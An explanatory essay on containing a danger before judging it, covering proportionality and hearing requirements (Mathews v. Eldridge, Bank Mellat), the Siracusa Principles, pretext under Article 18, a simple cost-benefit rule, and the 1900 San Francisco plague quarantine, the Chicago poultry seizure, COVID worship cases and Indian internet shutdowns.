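# Containing a danger before judging it: proportionality, review and the risk of pretext

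## What it means to contain first and judge later

Containment means restricting what a person, company, service or AI system can do or reach, in order to stop harm, before anyone has decided who is at fault. Health officers do this when they close off a street during an outbreak. Regulators do it when they order a website offline while they investigate, and AI companies do it when they cut off one of their own models from the internet after an incident. Small containments happen every day, and hardly anyone objects. Containment becomes a problem when a restriction outlasts the alarm that prompted it, or when the people who imposed it turn out to have wanted it for other reasons.

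A bank contains first and judges later when it blocks a card on suspicion of fraud. For example, a bank sees three payments from a country its customer has never visited, and it blocks her card. The block is the containment, and the customer is the contained party, the one the restriction falls on. The bank doesn't yet know whether she is on holiday or a thief has her number. The block lasts until she calls or staff have looked at the payments, so it is an interim measure, a restriction for a limited time while someone establishes the facts. A week later the fraud team goes through the evidence, hears her account, and writes to tell her which payments it will refund and why. That letter is a final decision, a reasoned, documented ruling that comes after the evidence and is open to appeal, in this case to an ombudsman.

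The block rests on a guess about danger and the letter on a finding about what happened, so the block can be wrong without being a mistake. A bank that strands an honest traveller may have done the right thing on what it knew at two in the morning. She is still stranded, though, and so are the children with her at the hotel desk. They are innocent parties, a group that takes in everyone blameless whom either the danger or the containment harms. (The shopkeeper who sells a television to a card thief belongs to it too.)

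Three rules for judging a containment follow from the law and the arithmetic below:

1. Protect the innocent. This covers the people whom the restriction hurts as well as the people whom the danger would hurt.
2. Match the demonstrated danger. The restriction should be as wide as the evidence supports, and alarm is not evidence.
3. Stay open to review. The contained party needs a way to have the restriction examined, and officials have to lift it when the reasons for it go.

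The rules conflict. To protect the thief's next victim, the bank should block quickly and widely, but the block should also match the evidence, and the bank has the least evidence in the first hour.

### Acting before a hearing

An authority ordinarily gives a party notice and a chance to answer before restricting it. Lawyers call this prior hearing pre-deprivation process. An authority that skips it owes the party a later review (post-deprivation process), a chance to have the restriction examined and lifted after it takes effect. There are three usual grounds for replacing a prior hearing with a later review.

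An authority can justify acting before a hearing on three grounds. The first is that the harm would occur before a hearing could finish. The US Supreme Court accepted this ground in 1908, when it let Chicago seize food that inspectors judged rotten. The second is that notice would defeat the measure, since a thief who hears that a block is coming will empty the account first. Lawyers call both kinds of urgency exigency. The third ground, which doesn't require urgency, is that the restriction is brief and easily undone, so a mistake does little harm and the authority can correct it afterwards.

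None of these grounds lasts long. An imminent harm either happens or recedes. Once a freeze takes effect, warning the owner can no longer defeat it, so the worry about tipping them off ends. A restriction in its third month can no longer be justified as brief. A ground that excuses the lack of a prior hearing therefore does not excuse a slow review afterward.

The availability of a later review does not by itself excuse a failure to hear the affected party first. On 9 October 2009, the UK Treasury issued a direction restricting a major Iranian commercial bank's access to the UK's financial markets because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The Treasury gave the bank no notice, so the bank had no chance to make its case beforehand. The bank then challenged the direction in court. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the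 Treasury had a duty to hear the bank before acting, even though the bank could go to court afterwards.

### The Mathews balance

When a full hearing will follow a restriction, American courts use a three-part balancing test to decide how much of a hearing someone needs before the restriction takes effect. The test comes from a case about disability benefits that had nothing to do with danger, but it has shaped the law of urgent restrictions.

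Eldridge had received disability benefits since June 1968. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively found that his disability had ended in May. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed one point and replied that the agency already had enough evidence to prove his case. The agency kept to its finding, the Social Security Administration accepted it, and the payments stopped after July. Eldridge sued for an evidentiary hearing before any cutoff. The Supreme Court had required such hearings for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), allowing them to confront adverse witnesses and argue in person before an impartial decision-maker. Two lower courts agreed with Eldridge,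 but the Supreme Court reversed them in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), with Justice Powell writing for a majority of six.

Powell began with the private interest. A claimant who eventually won would get full back pay, so the cutoff put at risk only the income he would have received while he waited. Powell thought this a smaller loss than a welfare recipient's, because eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on poverty and a family that fell below subsistence could claim other aid. He acknowledged that the loss was not trivial. The wait from cutoff to a decision after a hearing exceeded a year, and he wrote of the "torpidity" of the process.

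The next factor covers two separate matters, the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong result and the probable value of adding a safeguard. Even if a procedure errs often, a hearing adds nothing unless it can catch those errors. Powell reasoned that disability decisions depend mostly on medical reports by specialists who have examined the claimant, which can be assessed almost as well in writing as in person, whereas welfare decisions often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Disability claimants could also see their whole file. Reviewers had overturned 58.6% of the reconsideration decisions that were appealed, but only 3.3% of all decisions. Powell gave neither figure controlling weight, because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal might mean that the file had changed.

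The last consideration was the government's interest, which in this case was money. Additional hearings would raise costs, and almost everyone facing a cutoff would request one if benefits continued in the meantime. Powell wrote that cost alone could not decide the question, but that funds were finite and the expense of protecting undeserving claimants might reduce the money available for deserving ones.

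The best point in Justice Brennan's dissent, which Justice Marshall joined, was what happened to Eldridge after his benefits stopped. A lender foreclosed on the family's home and creditors repossessed the furniture, so that Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed. Back pay would not undo the foreclosure. Powell's answer, in effect, was that procedural rules have to fit the general run of cases and not the rare exceptions. That may be right for a programme with millions of recipients, but it is much weaker for an order aimed at one company or one neighbourhood, where there is no general run of cases and somebody could have checked beforehand whether the loss was reversible.

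Eldridge had notice, reasons, access to the file and a chance to answer in writing before the money stopped. He lost only the right to a trial-like hearing at that stage. Powell's opinion therefore gives little support to an official who acts without notifying the contained party. Such an official has to rely on the third factor, the public interest, carrying great weight, as it does when the safety of strangers is at stake and not an administrative budget. Courts still use the balancing test for different kinds of restrictions, and in 2026 a US court applied it to the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

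### How large a restriction may be

The Mathews balance governs procedure. An authority could give a flawless hearing and then impose something absurdly heavy, so a separate test has to govern size. In much of the world that test is proportionality: a measure must serve a legitimate aim, actually help, be the least restrictive one that works, and cost less than it protects. Lord Sumption, for the majority in the Bank Mellat case, put it as four questions, which the UK Human Rights Blog, in *Supreme Court* (2013), quotes in full. In paraphrase:

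1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that objective?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Given the answers so far and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

The last two questions sound alike but test different things. In the bank card example, the question about less intrusive measures is whether the bank could have blocked only foreign payments, so that the customer could still buy petrol at home. If it could have, the full block fails that test. If it couldn't, because the thief is operating in her home town, the full block is the mildest measure that works. It can still fail on balance if the suspicious payment was for four dollars and the block leaves her without insulin.

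Judges can agree on the questions and still disagree on the answers. Lord Reed wrote the scholarly account of proportionality in the same case, and Lord Sumption endorsed it, but Lord Reed was in the minority. The majority found that the Treasury had not adequately justified singling out this one bank. Even so, Lord Sumption stressed that a court applying the test does not take over the decision-maker's job. A later judgment on British sanctions powers, *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, uses Lord Reed's version of the four limbs. The test is useful because it forces the authority to answer each question with facts, and an official who has never considered a narrower measure has no answer to the third.

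### Emergencies

Governments often argue that a real emergency suspends this sort of accounting. According to *Siracusa Principles*, by the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists, 31 experts in international law met in Siracusa, Italy, in the spring of 1984 to work out how far that is true. They examined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets states restrict many of the rights it protects. Their conclusions are not a treaty and address states, not companies, but they are still the most careful list available of what an honest emergency measure looks like.

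The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1984) distinguish limitations from derogations. A limitation is an ordinary restriction on a right, for instance on grounds of public health or public safety. The state must justify it, use no more restrictive means than the purpose requires, and leave people a way to challenge abuse. A derogation sets aside the state's obligation under the treaty for the length of an emergency. The Principles allow this only when an exceptional danger, actual or imminent, threatens the life of the nation. The danger must affect the whole population and all or part of the territory, and it must threaten people's physical integrity, the state's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulty alone does not qualify, nor does unrest that falls short of a grave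 and imminent threat.

Once the threshold is met, the state must officially proclaim the emergency under procedures already set out in its law, and tell the other parties to the treaty what it has suspended, why, and for how long. It must assess the necessity of each measure separately. No measure may be more severe, last longer or cover a wider area than the threat strictly requires, and a derogation is not strictly required if ordinary limitations would be enough. The legislature must review the need for the measures promptly and then periodically, affected people must have remedies, and the government's own judgment of necessity is not conclusive. Afterwards the state must restore the rights in full, review the lasting consequences, and compensate people who suffered injustice. Some protections, such as the right to life and the ban on torture, stay in place throughout.

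A measure to contain a single service or product rarely addresses anything close to a threat to the life of the nation. Most such measures are limitations, and an official who describes one as a response to a national emergency must show that the facts justify emergency powers. The Siracusa Principles bar a state from using national security as a pretext for vague or arbitrary limitations, and from imposing an emergency measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". That last condition is the strictest in the document, and it conflicts with any policy of acting on small probabilities, as the arithmetic below shows.

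### Pretext

A pretext is a stated safety reason that hides a measure's real purpose. A proportionality test can expose some pretexts, because a measure that serves a hidden purpose often fits the stated one poorly. But a pretextual measure can also fit its stated purpose well, as when a government has good grounds to detain a suspect but does so because he is a rival.

Under Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict a right only for the purposes that the Convention allows for that restriction. In its *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights says the article aims to prohibit the misuse of power. The court traces this aim to drafters who feared that a state would adopt small measures "with the pretext of organising the exercise of these freedoms" that had the opposite effect. An applicant can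 invoke Article 18 only together with another right, such as liberty. The court can find a breach of Article 18 even where the restriction of that other right was otherwise lawful, but such findings are rare.

For a long time, the court's judgments left unclear what happens when a state has both a good purpose and a bad one, and how anyone proves the bad one. The Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, addressed both questions in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* on 28 November 2017. The Georgian authorities had arrested Merabishvili, a former minister, on 21 May 2013, after his party lost power. They had reason to think he might flee, because he had earlier tried to cross the border with a fake passport. The Grand Chamber accepted that his arrest and initial detention were lawful, and it did not accept that their main aim was to remove him from politics.

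By the autumn the case for holding Merabishvili had weakened, but a Georgian court refused his request for release without giving reasons. In the early hours of 14 December 2013, officials secretly took him from his cell to the Chief Public Prosecutor, who pressed him for information about the death of a former prime minister and the former president's bank accounts. The government denied this and said the prison camera footage had been automatically deleted after twenty-four hours, although a deputy minister who had run the reform of the camera system said footage was kept for a month. The Grand Chamber believed Merabishvili and held that the purpose of his detention had changed from investigating suspected crimes to extracting information.

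The court reached this result by asking which purpose was predominant. A measure with both a proper and an improper purpose breaches Article 18 if the improper one was predominant, but not if it was secondary. The judges distinguished sharply between authorities who act for the permitted reason and also welcome some other advantage, and authorities who use the permitted reason as a cover. Strasbourg Observers (2017) called this an entirely new standard, one that depends on all the circumstances as they evolve over time. The Grand Chamber also dropped the demand in some earlier judgments for "direct and incontrovertible proof". The court can rely on circumstantial evidence, and it may draw inferences when a government that alone holds the relevant records fails to produce them. In an earlier case from Azerbaijan, it had inferred a wish to silence an opposition politician from the absence of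 any reasonable suspicion and the close timing of his blog posts, an official denunciation, the charges and the arrest.

The court found the breach of Article 18 by nine votes to eight, and three of the nine rejected the predominant-purpose test itself. Their objection is understandable, since the test tolerates an official who locks up an opponent for a good reason and is glad to have that reason. The Grand Chamber replied that the alternative would make nearly every government that pleaded one aim too many an abuser of power. Verfassungsblog's *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) credited the judges with answering what a bad-faith violation is and how to prove one, but not what response it deserves. The test has stayed in use. *Article 18*, the European Court of Human Rights' list of recent cases, includes *Sytnyk v. Ukraine* of April 2025, in which the court found that a prosecution supposedly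 meant to prevent corruption was predominantly an attack on the applicant's moral and professional integrity.

For containment, the holding about change over time matters most. An official can impose a restriction in good faith and later keep it in bad faith. A review limited to whether the original order was justified will therefore miss the most common kind of pretext, in which a real scare leads to a restriction and someone keeps it because they find the power useful.

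### A decision rule

The legal tests tell an official what to weigh and leave the weighing to judgment. A little arithmetic makes the judgment easier to inspect. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, h the daily harm if it is, r the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and c the measure's daily cost to innocent parties. Then contain only if

p × h × r > c

and, among the measures that pass, choose the one with the largest difference between the two sides.

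The left side is the harm that the measure can be expected to prevent in a day. The right side should include the contained party's own losses to the extent that it may be blameless, which at a low p is most of the time. (It can be blameless even when the danger is certain. Someone who carries an infection has usually done nothing wrong.)

Suppose a payment service may have a flaw that exposes its customers. A regulator can take the broad measure of shutting down the whole service or the narrow one of suspending only the suspect feature. If the flaw is real, it does 500 units of harm a day (all numbers here are invented). The broad measure prevents 80% of that harm but does 25 units of harm a day to innocent users. The narrow measure prevents 70% and does 5 units.

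| Measure | p | Expected harm prevented per day | Cost to innocent parties per day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.10 | 40 | 25 | +15 |
| Narrow | 0.10 | 35 | 5 | +30 |
| Broad | 0.04 | 16 | 25 | −9 |
| Narrow | 0.04 | 14 | 5 | +9 |

At a probability of 0.1 both measures are worth having, and the narrow one is worth twice as much although it stops less harm. The broad measure's extra tenth of protection has an expected value of 5 a day (0.1 × 500 × 0.1), but it adds 20 a day to the burden on innocent users. On these numbers, the regulator should suspend the feature if the probability is below 0.4 and shut the service if it is above. To match the demonstrated danger, the regulator must therefore be ready to widen a measure if the evidence of danger strengthens, as well as to narrow it if the evidence weakens.

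Suppose an engineer's report lowers p to 0.04. The broad measure now loses 9 a day, though only the evidence has changed, while the narrow one still gains 9. The broad measure breaks even at a probability of 0.0625 and the narrow one at about 0.014, so the broad order needs much closer watching. If the regulator shuts the service and takes ten days to read the report, the result is 90 worse than if it had lifted the order at once, and 180 worse than if it had switched to the narrow measure. This is the argument for a sunset, a date on which a measure ends unless someone renews it and gives reasons, because otherwise the loss continues until someone reviews the measure.

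An interim measure lowers the expected loss during a hearing, which gives the regulator time to conduct it properly. On the same numbers, the expected loss is 50 a day with nothing in force and 20 a day with the narrow measure. That 20 consists of 15 from harm that still gets through and 5 from the burden on innocent users.

### Where the rule gives out

The rule treats each day as separate and assumes that containing tomorrow works as well as containing today, which is not true of some harms. Suppose p is only 0.01 but the harm doubles daily. On the first day the broad measure prevents an expected 4 units of harm, far less than the 25 units of loss it causes, and it passes the test only on the fourth day, when the expected figure reaches 32. By then the danger may have spread so far that r is close to zero. For harm that accelerates or can't be reversed, an official has to compare whole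 courses of events, including the options that waiting would remove. This favours acting earlier. But containment can also do irreversible damage, as Eldridge's house shows. A small company that loses its customers during a two-month suspension may not get them back, so c is not a fixed daily amount either. When both acting and waiting could do permanent harm, the best measure is often the one that keeps the most options open for a week.

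A second difficulty is that the official doesn't know the value of p, but a rough range can sometimes be enough to choose between measures. If p lies somewhere between 0.01 and 0.2, the narrow measure yields between a loss of 1.5 a day and a gain of 65, and the broad one between a loss of 21 and a gain of 55. The narrow measure is better across the whole range, so the official can choose it without a more precise estimate.

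When the possible harm h is enormous, even a tiny probability p can make the expected harm outweigh any harm from containment, so an official who may choose p freely can justify anything. The Siracusa experts' refusal to accept a mere apprehension of potential danger prevents this. Taken literally, it also rules out containing a ruinous danger that has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, which seems wrong. A workable reading is that p may be low but must be based on something the contained party can see and dispute, such as a test result, an incident or a known mechanism. The state, which bears the burden of justification under the United Nations text, would then have to show how it arrived at p.

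The rule also assumes that the person applying it cares only about the two sides of the inequality. Suppose the regulator privately gains 20 a day from the broad measure, because the service has embarrassed him or competes with a friend's, and gains nothing from the narrow one. At p = 0.1 he prefers the broad measure by 35 to 30. At p = 0.04 he still prefers it, by 11 to 9, even though it does net harm to everyone else. If his private gain were 2, he would choose the narrow measure both times, as an honest regulator would. The Grand Chamber drew roughly this line between an added advantage and a cover. Outsiders cannot observe the private gain, but they can observe which measure he chose, which narrower ones he had rejected, and what he did on the day the engineer's report arrived.

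## Plague quarantine in San Francisco and food seizure in Chicago

On 6 March 1900 a San Francisco police surgeon examined the body of Wong Chut King, who had died in the basement of a Chinatown hotel, and noticed swollen lymph glands. The city's bacteriologist thought he saw bubonic plague bacilli in a sample under his microscope. That night he took material to Joseph Kinyoun, the federal quarantine officer, whose laboratory could test it on animals, a process that would take at least four days.

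By the next morning police had roped off Chinatown and were letting only white people through. The board of health lifted the cordon on 9 March because of the public outcry and because the test animals still looked healthy. Two guinea pigs and a rat died on 11 March. Officials rarely have a stronger case for an interim measure than when a laboratory result will end it in four days. But the board applied this restriction by race and lifted it two days before the result came.

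### The inoculation order

More deaths followed in the spring, and on 18 May the board resolved that plague existed in the city. Walter Wyman, the surgeon general who ran the federal Marine Hospital Service, had already advised Kinyoun to guard the ferries and railway stations against Chinese travellers only, and to go from house to house with Haffkine's prophylactic, an early plague vaccine. On 21 May President McKinley approved a regulation that let Wyman forbid railways and ships to carry "Asiatics or other races liable to the disease". Wyman told Kinyoun to let no Asian person leave the state without his certificate. In practice Chinese residents got the certificate by accepting the vaccine.

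Kinyoun called vaccination voluntary because nobody had to leave San Francisco. He also told Wyman that he would exempt Chinese travellers who had not come from the affected area, as he was already doing for some Japanese travellers. Eighteen Chinese residents accepted the vaccine on 21 May, all to leave the city, while most of Chinatown shut its doors to the inspectors. Wong Wai, a merchant, sued on behalf of the city's 25,000 Chinese residents.

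In *Wong Wai v. Williamson* (1900), federal circuit judge William Morrow noted that nobody had declared a single house or block infected, and that Chinese residents could go wherever they liked among the city's 350,000 people but couldn't leave. The order did nothing to protect San Francisco if they were carrying plague. If officials were worried about other towns, it is hard to see why they still let everyone else take the train, including a white shopkeeper from next door to a house where someone had died. The defendants' lawyer suggested that Asian people caught plague more easily, but offered no evidence.

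The judge found a more serious fault, which was that the order contradicted Wyman's own instructions for the vaccine. Doctors were to give it before exposure and never to someone who might already be infected, because it could kill an infected person. It was therefore suitable for people about to enter an infected place, but officials were giving it to people about to leave one, for whom the instructions prescribed a different serum. So even someone who accepted all the government's medical claims would have had to reject the order.

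Kinyoun's defence rested on a telegram from Wyman. Morrow pointed out that the telegram did not specify what examination or treatment a traveller needed to get the certificate, and that nothing before the court showed that the president had found plague anywhere in the country. McKinley had in fact approved the regulation along with a memorandum that listed the suspected and confirmed cases by date, but the officials lost the point because they had not shown this evidence to the judge.

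Morrow also drew on *Ho Ah Kow v. Nunan* (1879), an older case about a claimed health measure. A San Francisco ordinance required every county jail prisoner's hair to be cropped to an inch, and the sheriff had enforced it by cutting off a Chinese man's queue. The man's religion treated losing the queue as a disgrace that would follow him after death. Field called the claim that the ordinance protected health "notoriously a mere pretense". He reasoned that health would rarely require hair to be cut so short, and that the legislature had put the board of health, not the body that passed the ordinance, in charge of sanitation in the jail. Morrow wrote that such observations were "not entirely inappropriate" to the plague regulations.

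### The line around Chinatown

The court issued its injunction on 28 May, according to a later ruling in *Wong Wai v. Williamson* (1900). That day the board of health reported nine plague deaths to the city's legislature, the board of supervisors, and asked for power to quarantine the district. The supervisors passed an ordinance at once, and on 29 May the health board closed twelve blocks "until further notice". The new order corrected faults in the old one, because it had legislative authority, applied to an identified area and did not mention race in its text.

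Jew Ho kept a grocery at 926 Stockton Street, inside the line, and many of his customers lived outside it. He sued for himself and for more than 10,000 Chinese residents of the district. The board answered that a competent health department had investigated and decided, and that no court could reopen its decision. Morrow (1900), in *Jew Ho v. Williamson et al*, rejected this. He relied on Supreme Court decisions under which judges must ask whether a health measure has a real or substantial relation to health, and whether its means are reasonably necessary and not unduly oppressive. (Those questions are close relatives of the proportionality test.)

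The board admitted that it did not know whether Jew Ho had ever had plague. Morrow accepted that officials could not investigate 10,000 people one at a time, but he counted this against the quarantine. If a measure covers so many people that officials know nothing about most of them, they will struggle to show that those people need restricting.

Morrow's main argument was that the quarantine gave plague, if it was present, every chance to spread. In a quarantine, officials close the house, ship or railway car where the sick person is, so that as few people as possible come into contact with the disease. The Chinatown line cut contact between the district and the rest of the city but not within the district, where people bought food and mixed freely, including people from houses where someone had supposedly died of plague. The board claimed deaths in seven or eight of the twelve blocks. Two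 or three blocks had had no suspected case, but the police were holding families from those blocks together with people from the infected ones. The only more dangerous course Morrow could think of was to confine the Chinese population of the whole city, which was roughly what officials had done earlier in May.

The quarantine line may have prevented some harm outside it, but for the people inside, r in the decision rule was negative. Stronger evidence of plague would have made the order worse for them.

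The quarantine line officially followed the streets, but in practice it ran behind certain buildings. On Jew Ho's own block of Stockton Street, it excluded two premises belonging to people of another race and enclosed their Chinese neighbours. The board explained that Chinese residents might infect one another. Morrow thought this insufficient and applied *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, in which the Supreme Court had condemned San Francisco's treatment of Chinese laundries because officials enforced a law that appeared fair "with an evil eye and an unequal hand".

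This test for a bad purpose differs from the Strasbourg court's, which looks for the predominant purpose. The San Francisco board probably had mixed motives. Its bacteriologists had a well-founded fear of plague, while the mayor, James Phelan, was calling Chinese residents a constant menace to public health. A judge who had to decide which motive predominated might have sided with the board, since the fear was real. Morrow could decide the case without determining what anyone on the board wanted, because he could see where the police had put the quarantine line.

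On 15 June the judge ended the seventeen-day general quarantine. The board could still quarantine any house or place that it had reason to believe was infected, and cut it off completely from the rest of the community. Patients could keep their own physicians. The two sides disagreed about what the bodies showed, and the ruling also allowed a physician chosen by the Chinese association, whom the residents trusted, to observe autopsies.

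Even after the ruling, a steamship company refused on 16 June to sell Wong Wai passage to Eureka, further up the California coast, and four other Chinese residents swore that they could not travel without Kinyoun's certificate. According to *Wong Wai v. Williamson*, the officials then faced a complaint that they had disobeyed the May injunction.

### The plague was real

Several physicians swore that the dead had suffered from pneumonia, typhoid or syphilis, and one argued that real plague in such crowded streets would already have produced hundreds of cases. Morrow wrote that if the question were his to decide, he would have to hold that plague had never existed in San Francisco. But the board's physicians swore that it had, and he left the question to the board. He added that health officials must act on even a suspicion of contagious disease, without waiting for every doctor to agree.

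He was wrong about the plague. In February 1901, three outside scientists appointed by the federal government studied six cases and found plague in all of them. By the time the epidemic ended in 1904, officials had identified 121 cases, 119 of them fatal.

State officials spent much of that time denying the plague. The state board of health announced on 21 May 1900 that there was none in the city. Governor Henry Gage, who was close to the railways and the city's merchants, kept up the denial for more than two years. He accused federal officers, and Kinyoun in particular, of injecting plague bacteria into corpses. He backed an unsuccessful bill to censor press reports and signed laws restricting what doctors could report. When the three scientists confirmed the disease, his representatives persuaded the federal government to hold back their findings by promising a quiet clean-up. They also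 got Kinyoun removed from his post.

Residents of Chinatown had their own reasons to keep quiet. In January, officials in Honolulu had set fire to infected houses, and when the wind changed, the fire burned nearly all of that city's Chinatown and left 6,000 people homeless. Families in San Francisco hid their sick and their dead from the inspectors. *Annotations* (1902), a column in the British journal *The Hospital*, counted more than thirty cases in seven months and exactly as many deaths. Since plague does not kill everyone who catches it, the column explained, equal numbers meant that families were hiding the sick and officials were hearing only of those who were about to die.

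The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how many cases officials missed. Plague returned in 1907, and by the following June the city had recorded 160 cases and 78 deaths, a death rate of about 49%. If the disease had been equally deadly in the first epidemic, 119 deaths would imply roughly 240 cases, about twice the number on record. This is a guess, since treatment and reporting differed between the two epidemics and some deaths must also have gone unrecorded. Still, nobody disinfected the houses of the patients officials missed.

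San Francisco restricted Chinatown's residents too harshly while doing too little to contain the plague. Because officials denied the outbreak, Colorado, Texas and Louisiana imposed quarantines on California. The denial may also have given the disease time to establish itself among the state's ground squirrels, from which it later spread to other states, although the squirrels may have carried it before 1900. Private gain can tempt an official to refuse a restriction as well as to keep one. Gage had trade to protect, and he did not have to live in the affected district. The harsh measures and the denial reinforced each other. Residents who had seen the cordon and the vaccine had little reason to report a fever, and the shortage of living patients became the physicians' best evidence that there was no plague. The danger also gave people who disliked Chinatown a new argument against it. *Notes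 and News* (1903), from the same journal, reported a feeling that the city could not stamp out plague without abolishing the district, and supposed that only "a few curious visitors" would regret it.

Morrow was also wrong about how plague spreads. Bubonic plague spreads mainly through the fleas of infected rats, and a police cordon does not stop rats. Researchers had published this before 1900, but few doctors were acting on it. Confining people near the rats was therefore a bad idea for a reason Morrow did not give, and his house-by-house quarantine would not have stopped the rats either. *Medical Opinion and Movement* (1908) described how officials in the second outbreak trapped rats in large numbers, combed out and counted their fleas, and rat-proofed buildings. Of 1,371 rats examined, 19 carried plague, and no human case had occurred in San Francisco since 20 December. Once officials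 understood how plague spread, the best measure available was rat control, which hardly restricted anyone.

### Forty-seven barrels of poultry

Both San Francisco rulings concerned the reach and fairness of a restriction. The judge did not say in either ruling that the board should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court took up that question a few years later in a Chicago case about frozen chickens.

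On 2 October 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded forty-seven barrels of poultry, which they said had gone putrid. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize, condemn and destroy such food immediately. The company refused, said the poultry was sound, and argued that the Constitution entitled it to a hearing before anyone destroyed the poultry. The inspectors then stopped the whole business, which usually held about two million dollars' worth of goods in the warehouse, and threatened to arrest anyone who tried to move goods in or out.

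In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), Justice Peckham of the U.S. Supreme Court called the city's stoppage of the company's business arbitrary and wholly indefensible. The company's lawyer had chosen not to press that point because he wanted a ruling on the ordinance, and the Court ruled against the company on that question. Peckham wrote that rotten food kept for sale endangers the lives of those who may eat it, and that a city may destroy it without a hearing because the inspector's finding does not bind the owner. The owner can sue afterwards, and the people who destroyed the food must then prove to a jury that it was unfit to eat or pay damages.

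The company had a good reply. The usual reason for skipping a hearing is urgency, and this poultry was in a freezer, where the company said it would keep for another three months. Peckham answered that somebody would have to guard it, at some expense, through a hearing that might drag on indefinitely, and that the barrels might slip out anyway. He left it largely to legislators to decide when an emergency justifies acting without a hearing. This is the weakest part of the opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court did not ask how much a guard or a seal would cost, and a seal would have allowed the company to get its poultry back. The argument supports taking the barrels out of the company's hands, but gives much less support to destroying them before anyone else has looked.

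The company also complained that burning the chickens would destroy the evidence an owner needed to prove they had been wholesome. The burden of proof partly answers this objection, because the officials have to prove that the food was bad. The missing evidence therefore hurts their case first, and a careful inspector will keep a sample. But a jury may still believe an inspector who testifies from memory that the food smelled bad.

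Under Peckham's rule, an inspector who is wrong must pay the owner himself. Peckham relied on *Miller v. Horton*, a Massachusetts case about a horse that officials killed because a board of health declared that it had glanders, a contagious disease. The board's order did not settle whether the horse was sick, and officials who acted on it did so "at their peril". This protects owners, but inspectors may hesitate to destroy food that really is poisonous if an honest mistake could cost them their savings. The Massachusetts court mentioned another arrangement, in which a statute provides compensation to the owner if the property turns out to have been harmless. An inspector can then act quickly, and the public pays for a mistake made for its benefit. American courts have since given officials wide immunity from damages, so an owner who relies on Peckham's remedy today may recover nothing unless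 a legislature has provided for compensation.

Justice Brewer dissented without giving reasons. Even on the majority's terms, the ruling is a poor precedent for a quarantine like Chinatown's. The inspectors claimed to have found the danger in particular barrels, while the San Francisco board knew nothing about most of the people it confined. Damages can also compensate an owner for destroyed chicken, but a later suit would have done little for a grocer who lost customers and nothing for a family that caught plague inside the quarantine line. The residents therefore needed a court that could lift the restriction while it was still in force.

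### Judges and epidemics

Morrow's mistake about the plague strengthens the argument that courts should stay out of epidemics. Judges have no medical training, they hear from whichever experts the parties can afford, and their errors may kill people outside the case. The classic support for this view is the Supreme Court's decision in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, required residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused because an earlier vaccination had made him ill, and a court fined him five dollars. He wanted to prove that vaccination was useless or dangerous. The justices upheld the law by seven votes to two, and Justice Harlan wrote that legislators, not judges or juries, should choose between medical theories.

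Harlan still allowed a court to intervene if a measure had no real or substantial relation to public health, or if officials used their power arbitrarily or went far beyond what safety required. He also indicated that the law should not apply to an adult whose health the vaccine would seriously endanger. Both San Francisco orders would still have been invalid under those limits. When Morrow struck down the inoculation order, he relied on Wyman's instructions rather than substituting his own medical judgment for the government's.

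The COVID-19 cases were a much harder test of this division of labour. In May 2020, in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, the Supreme Court refused, 5–4, to block California's limits on attendance at worship. Chief Justice Roberts cited *Jacobson* and said that such judgments belong mainly to elected officials. By November, Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ginsburg, and in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* a majority of five blocked New York's caps of ten worshippers in its worst-hit zones and twenty-five in the next tier. Businesses that the state called essential faced no such cap. The majority noted that nobody had traced an outbreak to these congregations, and that the state could have tied the limit to the size of the churches, some of which could seat more than a thousand people.

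In February 2021, the justices' second *South Bay* ruling lifted California's complete ban on indoor worship in its worst-hit areas but left in place a 25% capacity limit and a ban on singing. The justices went further that April in *Tandon v. Newsom*, holding that a state that treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise must show that milder precautions would not work. They considered activities comparable if they carry similar risks.

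Someone has to decide which risks are similar, such as whether an hour of prayer in a full church is more like an hour in a shop or at a concert. Justice Kagan objected in the February case that judges are not scientists and were overriding people who were. She had a point, because that comparison depends on how the virus spreads through the air. No such knowledge was needed on Stockton Street, where two neighbours ran the same risk of plague and the police confined only the Chinese one. Judges can intervene more confidently when they can find the fault without choosing between medical theories, as when officials ignore their own instructions or treat identical cases differently. Where the comparison depends on disputed science, *Jacobson* is the better guide, provided that the officials can produce the scientific evidence.

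A court ruling may also come late. Jacobson waited until 1905 for a ruling on an order from 1902. The Brooklyn congregations waited about seven weeks after New York announced its zones, and by then the state had already moved them to a looser one. Roberts therefore saw no need to rule, but the majority did so because the governor could put the caps back at any time.

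## Internet shutdowns in India and the duty to publish and review

In India, officials regularly cut off the internet under orders they have not published, so anyone who wants to contest an order must first find out what it says. Jew Ho and Wong Wai, by contrast, could read the orders they challenged. Since 2017, India has had written rules for shutdown orders that provide for a named official, stated reasons and a review committee. Its experience is therefore a fair test of how far a review rule restrains a government that does not publish its orders.

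SFLC.in's *Let The Net Work 2.0* (2025), a survey by an Indian legal group that campaigns against shutdowns, defines an internet shutdown as a government's intentional disruption of internet access in a specific region for a set time. Often a state suspends mobile data in one or more districts. It may leave voice calls and fixed broadband running, or slow mobile service to 2G, which carries text but hardly any video. (Blocking a single service across a whole country, as some governments did to the chatbot Grok in January 2026, is a narrower measure.)

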